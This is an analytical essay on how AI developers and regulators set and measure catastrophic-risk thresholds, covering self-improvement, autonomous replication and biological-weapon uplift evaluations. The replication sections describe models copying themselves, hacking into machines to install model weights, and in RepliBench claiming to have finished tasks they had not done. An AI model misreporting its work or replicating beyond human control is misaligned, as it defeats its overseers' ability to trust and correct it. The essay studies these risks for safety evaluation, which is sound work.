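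OpenAI considers rivals' models only after assessing the danger of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. This is better than Meta's "uniquely" wording because OpenAI has to acknowledge that its model is dangerous before arguing that releasing it adds little risk. A company using Meta's wording could reach the same decision without declaring the danger. Microsoft is closer to Meta because it may consider existing tools and open-weight models, which anyone can download, when it decides what level a model has reached.

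Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and identifies "the minimal set of capabilities" that the model would need. If that analysis is right, a model that clearly lacks any of these capabilities has not reached the level. But some levels describe more than capabilities. In version 3.0, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required uplift that would cause extra "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could respond, so testers cannot determine it from the model's performance alone.

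The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) adds tracked capability levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change, explains that these levels require assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but has not yet reached a critical level. The levels are alert thresholds with their own safeguards, which makes a false alarm more burdensome but a missed alarm less dangerous.

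### Leading and lagging indicators in one threshold

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement combines a capability with its effect. In the version of April 2025, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026, a model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI gives two ways to recognise this:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must continue "sustainably for several months".

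Either indicator is enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a new model generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Each indicator covers a weakness in the other. If OpenAI relied only on the leading indicator, it would need a convincing test of a superhuman scientist, and research involves choosing questions and waiting for experiments as well as writing code. A model might beat human scientists on every available test but speed up research very little because computing power was scarce. A company might also fail to recognise a superhuman scientist because its tests were too narrow or its elicitation was poor. Or the acceleration might come from thousands of ordinary agents, none of which would count as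 a superhuman scientist. The lagging indicator would show how much research had sped up in each case.

It would do so late, however. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress before the lagging indicator was met as it would have made in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The "or" between the two indicators therefore matters, because if the policy required both, a company with strong evidence of a superhuman research agent could continue for months while it waited to see whether progress sped up.

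The lower threshold, High, is also defined by an outcome. The model's effect must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. The researchers did not all have such assistants, so OpenAI has to estimate how much the assistants would have contributed.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator is too late and too vague. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the indicator is met, and notes that Anthropic used a doubling of pace instead of a fivefold increase. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement in a way that outsiders could check, or said how many months count as "several." The critique also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5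 system card with no external evaluators.

It proposes instead a halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This rule would be clearer and might give earlier warning, but it would again depend on how well success at test tasks predicts faster research. Keeping the lagging indicator as a backup would guard against an error in that prediction.

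OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models and the environments they work in. OpenAI could define these terms in that revision.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines the catastrophe itself in some detail. As xAI quotes the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

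- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These figures are much lower than those the companies chose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. "Materially contribute" is also easier to meet than "uniquely enable", because a model can materially contribute to an attack even if another model could have supported it equally well. Requiring the harm to come from a single incident makes the threshold harder to meet. A thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would total $2 billion, but none of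 them would come near the limit.

The law uses other measures to decide which companies it covers. According to TensorFeed, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither figure measures how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum considers training compute a useful first filter at best, since better algorithms can produce high-risk systems with less compute. Revenue is a worse guide, because a start-up with few customers could train a dangerous model. But an auditor can check revenue far more easily than a capability, and the revenue test spares small companies the cost of the heaviest duties.

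SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and specifies which companies are covered, but leaves most other decisions to developers. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow what it publishes. The developer chooses whether to use skill scores, whole tasks or uplift, and where to set the thresholds. xAI presented its December 2025 framework as complying with the law. The framework's only numerical limits concerned refusals and honesty, and xAI removed them six months later, when the law was in force.

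The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice places more conditions on thresholds. Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, requires developers to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities for each systemic risk they identify, so a threshold that mentioned only deaths or damage would not be enough. Developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates or propensities (what a model tends to do). The tiers must also be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

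OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable thresholds, but it defines them by describing what a model can do, without scores. Before deployment, it runs tests with preset performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. It warns that some of these tests can only help rule a threshold out, and it makes the final determination through "a holistic judgment". For harmful manipulation, OpenAI sets no tiers and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The developer therefore decides what to test and how much evidence is enough.

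The requirement for an unreached tier helps protect against saturation because a developer must describe something more dangerous than its present model. Astra appears to have reached the highest of OpenAI's published cybersecurity tiers, Tier 3, which has essentially the same wording as the Critical threshold that OpenAI decided Astra had met. Unless OpenAI has a higher tier in its unpublished documents, it will have to write one and decide how much more dangerous than Astra a model must be to reach it.

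## Autonomous replication: whole tasks against a list of skills

Several developers wrote thresholds for autonomous replication in 2023 and 2024, then removed or weakened them. The fear is of a model that obtains money and computing power without human help and uses them to keep copies of itself running. ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, turned this fear into a definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of replication to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

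- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from online crime
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into extra computing power
- install its own weights (the numbers that training produces) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another

A model doesn't have to escape from its developer to meet this definition. The researchers left escape out because someone might steal or leak the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still help limit the risk then. Once copies can multiply outside human control, a developer has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over several years. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great harm at that scale.

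### Twelve tasks in 2023

ARC Evals built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, using software that let the models run commands and, in three cases, browse the web. Each agent tried 12 tasks once. All four found a password on a computer. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small language model on a rented server, and phishing for a student's login details. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 runs, and the best agent completed 4 of the 12 tasks.

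The agents could often do individual steps but could not deal with the difficulties that came up along the way. In the phishing task, which the student had consented to, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page, and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. It also refused ten times to continue. The researchers overrode these refusals to find out what the agent could do, not what it was inclined to do.

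Each task had a definite result and so was end-to-end, but ARC Evals did not ask any agent to replicate, so the suite tested only parts of replication. ARC Evals chose tasks that any system able to replicate in the real world could very probably do, so failing them was evidence against the ability to replicate. It supplied account credentials for most tasks because otherwise one obstacle, such as opening an email account, could have caused failures throughout the suite.

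Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of replication, but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. Better software or further training might also make an existing model much more capable. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few tasks that an earlier version could not, possibly because of the extra training.

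### The 50% trigger and its replacements

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set its trigger for stronger safeguards at a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks that were simpler precursors to replication. These would test whether a model could accumulate resources (through fraud, for instance), find its way around computer systems, and carry out a coherent strategy. But the policy specified only placeholder tasks, and Anthropic still had to design the real tests with advice from ARC Evals.

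An aggregate score can also hide whether an agent has the ability that matters most. An agent could have scored 50% on ARC Evals' suite by finding the password, reading the BBC and Wikipedia pages, creating the Bitcoin wallet, making the phone call and counting the dogs in a photograph. It would not have needed to run a model on a new machine. This would be acceptable in an alert threshold, where a false alarm does little harm, but Anthropic had tied the score to expensive safeguards.

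Google DeepMind set no pass mark in its 2024 framework. A model reached the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself. This wording describes the feared outcome almost exactly, but to check it directly, testers would have had to let a model earn real money and spend it on real computers for long enough to show that the copies could last.

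In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reached by completing a wide range of advanced software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the new policy's statement that such tasks "could be precursors to full autonomous replication or automated AI R&D", so one set of tests could warn of both. Anthropic saw the checkpoint as a step towards managing the risks of fully autonomous systems, including any that earned revenue and used it to run copies of themselves that would be hard to shut down.

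Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks with other tests, which it considered a stronger assessment of the two-to-eight-hour standard. It acknowledged that, on one reading of the old policy, it should have amended the policy first. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

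Reaching the checkpoint required less of Anthropic than reaching the old threshold. The company aimed to have its stronger security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had not explained the downgrade and had promised only to evaluate the situation more thoroughly. The objection seems fair, because software tasks can give warning of two dangers, which is a good reason to use them as a test but doesn't explain why the company should have to do less when a model passes.

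Google DeepMind later dropped its autonomy level too, and OpenAI made self-replication a research topic instead of a threshold, according to the website Live in the Future. Software tasks are easier to score than a model's attempt to survive on the open internet, and developers need the results anyway to judge whether a model can automate research. But these tasks don't test whether a model can get past an identity check or hide from people looking for it.

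### RepliBench's list of skills

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, was the most detailed attempt to measure replication after that. Researchers designed it by adapting fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with an unwanted event and works back through everything that has to happen first. They identified four domains and divided them into 20 families of tasks. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

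| Domain | Examples of tasks | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, or pass an identity check with a fabricated photo ID | Handled providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, but failed the identity check completely |
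| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on a network of machines, which must then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines to a fixed specification | Struggled to set up robust, lasting copies |

The institute tested seven frontier models in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 of them. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would score just above 50%. If that model had to pass four such tests in a row, with one independent try at each, it would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts. The best model was therefore much further from replication than its results on 15 of 20 families might suggest,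 though a model that could retry each step and keep its progress would do far better.

The institute split replication into skills partly because a realistic test of the whole task would need a realistic security environment, which is hard to build. It also wanted evidence that could rule the danger out, and argued that a model that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate. It did not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate.

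Models' unwillingness to do some tasks complicates this argument. Some models took no action but claimed to have finished. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. A model that scores zero because it is reluctant might still succeed after someone trains the reluctance away. ARC Evals had overridden refusals in 2023 for this reason.

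RepliBench showed a clear upward trend across models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of the underlying abilities were still improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

### The Fudan claim

Before the institute published RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that models could already replicate from start to finish. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two open-weight models to make a running copy of themselves on the local device. A trial succeeded if the model produced a separate, working copy with the same functions, without human help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five of ten. In one failed trial, the model shut down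 the program that was running it.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If five succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81%. But a few genuine successes are enough to show that a model has an ability at all, so most of the dispute was about what the models had succeeded at.

Each model started in a folder that held its own weights and all the code it needed, on hardware that could run two copies. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, described the task as copying an already working installation to another folder on the same computer "with a bit of tinkering". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a longer critique on the same forum, calls the task "rather trivial" and points out that it does not meet METR's definition because the models made no money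 and bought no computing power. The critique still accepts that the result was real and that OpenAI had reported failures on similar tasks.

A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), gave the model less help. The model had to obtain access to a separate virtual machine, move its files there, and find and install software that the researchers had deliberately left off a list. The researchers still supplied the login details, the start-up scripts and a free graphics processor. Of 32 models, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, including some with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. No model that averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. Above that level, the benchmark was only a rough guide to success. The correlation between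 its scores and the success rate was 0.69, so the scores accounted for about half of the variation in success rate.

Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had failed to draw out their models' full ability. The companies' more capable models had failed many similar component tasks, such as getting access to a machine and installing a small open model on it. The 2024 paper describes Fudan's own improvement as slight, since it only required the agent to plan three steps ahead and divide its reasoning under set headings. The team's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, calls it a "novel capability elicitation technique" that solved a long-standing problem. Either description could be right, because the experiments don't separate the effect of better prompting from that of an easier task. Running Fudan's agent on the companies' tasks would have separated the two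 effects, but the companies had not published enough detail.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its weakest category, because the two studies it examined, Fudan's and RepliBench, conflict. The results are easier to reconcile than that rating suggests, because a model can be good at starting a copy when it has the files and the hardware but still be unable to obtain either against resistance.

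### Break-ins and television boxes in 2026

In 2026 the research group Palisade tested some of what Fudan had left out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes what the group believes is the first case of a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of itself there. The copy could then break into another machine and repeat the process, and the researchers recorded a chain of three such steps. Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed a model in 81% of attempts, well ahead of GPT-5.4. Both models, however, installed the weights of an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family rather than their own.

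The main objection is that the targets were weak. Live in the Future argues that well-run data centres have stronger authentication, isolate their machines from one another and fix known flaws automatically. Owners protect the machines with the best chips most carefully.

In October, two Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices that almost nobody protects, such as television boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, as did stronger models. *A language model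 on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

The researchers call the result an upper bound because those devices had an access port with no authentication. Their critics, in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), add that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. Speed is another limit. A 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 real television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, at which rate 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might need days to double in number, and that no complete one exists yet.

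They also compared results on the individual steps of a problem with results on the whole sequence. The small models would have looked nearly ready from the steps alone, but the whole sequence showed that they were not. Larger models had already completed the sequence, so the researchers could estimate that small ones would do so by the end of 2026 if improvement continued at its historical rate.

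### Which measure gave the better warning

RepliBench gave a more useful warning than ARC Evals' whole tasks of 2023. About a year before Palisade's result, it showed that models could do most of the parts of autonomous replication and were improving, and it identified the parts they still failed. A score of zero on eight of ARC Evals' tasks could not show how close the agents were to succeeding. Fudan's whole-task result came before RepliBench, but it warned only about copying files and starting programs, which are not the hard parts of surviving without human help.

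RepliBench was a less reliable guide to what would hold models back. The models it tested failed completely at the identity check, which the institute expected to keep them out of the ordinary financial system. Palisade's agents never faced an identity check because they took over machines instead of renting them. The institute had recognized that models might acquire computing power without money, but anyone who treated the failed check as proof of safety would have been wrong. Anthropic's software checkpoint avoids this mistake, but only because it doesn't specify which route a model would take.

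Nobody has yet tested the whole outcome that Google DeepMind described in 2024. None of these experiments required a model to pay for its own machines or to keep its copies running for months while people tried to remove them.

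## Biological weapons: knowledge tests against uplift trials

A model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, or help a team of scientists develop a new one. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for each danger, and both also cover chemical weapons. Under the current version, a model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons concerns help to a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist.

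In both cases people would do most of the physical work, so an uplift study is the most direct measure. But no study can involve making an actual weapon, so researchers substitute written plans, harmless viruses or defensive problems, each of which omits part of the real task.

### What the knowledge tests measure

The cheapest tests are question sets with fixed answers. LAB-Bench, for example, covers practical work across the life sciences, with one correct option per question. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which xAI once used for a proposed release limit, is harder. Its questions, written by experts, cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. More than half include an image. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

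Each VCT question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, largely because the scoring is strict.

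Zhang, Knight and colleagues also gave the test to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The table shows their results alongside Claude Mythos Preview's scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.1% |
| Novices with the internet and mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
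| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average on this test as notable, but its recent models all score more than twice that average. Their scores have also stopped rising. Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 59% for that model in July. When Anthropic later updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell to 55% and Mythos 5 rose to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, so the test can no longer show which of these models is more dangerous.

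Critics of such tests point out that laboratory work also takes skills people learn by doing, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The questions also come with the relevant facts selected and described in technical language. A novice at a laboratory bench may not notice what went wrong, let alone describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

Knowledge tests cost little to run, and they gave the earliest warning. By 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, when studies of people doing laboratory work were still rare and very small. But an early rise in test scores is a leading indicator only if laboratory success later follows, and a high VCT score does not show whether or when that will happen.

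### Trials with written plans

The early uplift studies asked people to answer questions or write plans. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some participants had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the research institute RAND reported on teams that had planned biological attacks on paper. It found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with a language model and those made without one.

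Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 gave a more worrying result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet and averaged 25% on the marking scheme. The group that also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, averaged 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

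The result was therefore just inside the acceptable range, but very uncertain. Anthropic's trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times. The fivefold trigger was also a problem because the control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score for everyone with the model would have been only a fourfold uplift.

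Anthropic decided it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for known weapons. In May 2025 it released the model with its ASL-3 protections, which include tighter security against model theft and classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The trial was one factor in that decision. With so few participants, treating 2.5 as safely below 2.8 would have been hard to defend, so caution was reasonable. But the multiple did not settle the decision, which a trigger is supposed to do.

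### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

Two larger studies, published in February 2026, tested novices with models from mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people and gave them questions and computer tasks from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, who had no science background, alternated between having the models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, stayed in one group and usually did a single task.

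With the models, average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models helped on every set except one long virology task, where all the participants had received the key scientific paper and the group without models scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%.

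*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Most participants were undergraduates, which fits Anthropic's description of people with basic technical backgrounds.

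The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

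The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial gave no sign that models helped people finish, but it could not rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

Some of the other results favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people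 had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

### How many participants a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. A standard approximation shows how much the lower success rates hurt. To detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

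n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. The factor 8.57 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting an improvement if the model makes no difference.

Suppose 5% of the control group succeed and the model doubles this to 10%. The part in square brackets is then 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² (0.0025) gives 55, and multiplying by 8.57 gives 471 people per group. The trial would need about 940 people in total, six times as many as took part.

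| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 86 |
| 10% | 20% | 214 |
| 5% | 10% | 471 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,530 |

For the rates that Hong and colleagues had expected, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to their own figure. They estimate that, because so few people in the internet group finished, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

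The hardest tasks resemble the danger most closely, but so few novices complete them that even a large effect is difficult to detect. This is a serious problem for any policy that waits for an uplift study. Easier tasks would make the trial a less valid measure of the danger, and giving participants more time would delay the result. Counting intermediate steps is easier, and in this trial it revealed differences that the main measure missed, but someone who completes more steps may still never finish the task.

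### Why plans and laboratory work gave different answers

Part of the difference comes from how the studies scored success. A marking scheme for a written plan gives credit for each good part, while the main laboratory measure required participants to complete three tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps, the models looked more useful in the laboratory too.

A model can also produce a written answer almost by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, and that many of the novices' answers probably contained text written by a model. A person can do well on such a test by copying the model's answer, but in the laboratory they have to carry out the advice and notice when it fails. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture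 for analysis.

Some of the evidence supports the argument about hands-on skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But participants did much better than expected at growing cells, which experts had thought would depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor. The models also seemed to help most with this task.

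Assembling DNA went worse. Participants had to work out which pieces and materials to use, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. At least part of the problem was therefore bad information. A later model might give better information, even to novices with the same manual skill, so the trial is weak evidence about models released since.

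Neither study covers the whole danger. The laboratory trial provided the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also simplified some tasks and split the work into separate parts. All of this made the work easier than a real attempt, though an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

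### The zone of ambiguity

On February 24, 2026, six days after the date on the laboratory paper, Anthropic admitted there was a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick tests neither rule out nor confirm the danger. The extensive laboratory trial it had supported had not settled the question.

The timing made this worse, because participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues received GPT-5 about two-thirds of the way through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended. On the day Anthropic published its admission, it also gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, which it considered substantially more capable than its previous models. A trial that needs several hundred more participants would probably finish even further behind the latest models.

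Anthropic treats its recent models as though they have reached the threshold for known weapons. It says in its system cards that it is hard to be confident either way, and it applies the stronger protections regardless. As with its sabotage reports, this means the company does not have to settle the question before each release. The approach is sensible when the evidence is ambiguous, as long as the safeguards are affordable and work well, but it would be harder to follow for a threshold that required the company to stop development.

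Anthropic still runs some trials on known weapons. For Mythos Preview's system card, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Experts checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six with only internet access, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

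This shows that the newer model was more helpful for writing protocols, but it is weaker evidence about the threshold. The participants had more training than the people the threshold describes, and Anthropic accepts that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, so the biologists added little to what it could write without them.

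### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic still has to decide whether its models have reached the threshold for novel weapons, and new wording for that threshold took effect on May 26, 2026. The Mythos Preview card, published that April, quotes the old version. Anthropic conceded that, under a very literal reading, that model and many others already gave "significant help" because they made scientists generally more productive. It said it would probably revise the policy to match the danger it had in mind, which was more like giving a team continuous access to a world-leading expert.

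| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

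The new threshold applies if the model lets such a team carry out the entire project, from design to use, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a few hundred top specialists. Like OpenAI's biology threshold, it has a fixed baseline, here a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

The revision makes the threshold harder to reach by requiring a more demanding kind of help, but easier to reach by requiring a smaller catastrophe. The change in the kind of help has mattered more so far. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report says that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the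 wording now considers only substitution for scarce expertise. For example, a team that already has its specialist might use a model to finish years sooner, which would not count as substitution.

A threshold that many existing models meet just by making scientists more productive is of little use, so Anthropic had good reason to change it. But it could have kept "significant help" as an alert threshold below the new one. Anthropic could then have recorded in its policy that models had reached the lower level, and attached safeguards to that level.

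### Testing whether a model can replace a specialist

The new wording requires a different comparison than an ordinary uplift study does. To find out whether a model can substitute for a specialist, researchers can give the model to both generalists and specialists and see whether the specialists still do better.

Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Each of six biologists with doctorates worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

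Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of the capability it feared, but six teams provide very little evidence. If a specialist background made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. In an uplift study, which looks for a difference between people with and without a model, too few participants can make a dangerous model look harmless. Here the worrying result is that specialists have no advantage, so having too few teams can easily hide a real advantage and make the model look more dangerous than it is. No teams worked without the model, so the exercise also could not show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

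The other human tests of Mythos 5 were less alarming. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it started with optimistic plans it later had to revise. Anthropic concluded that the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

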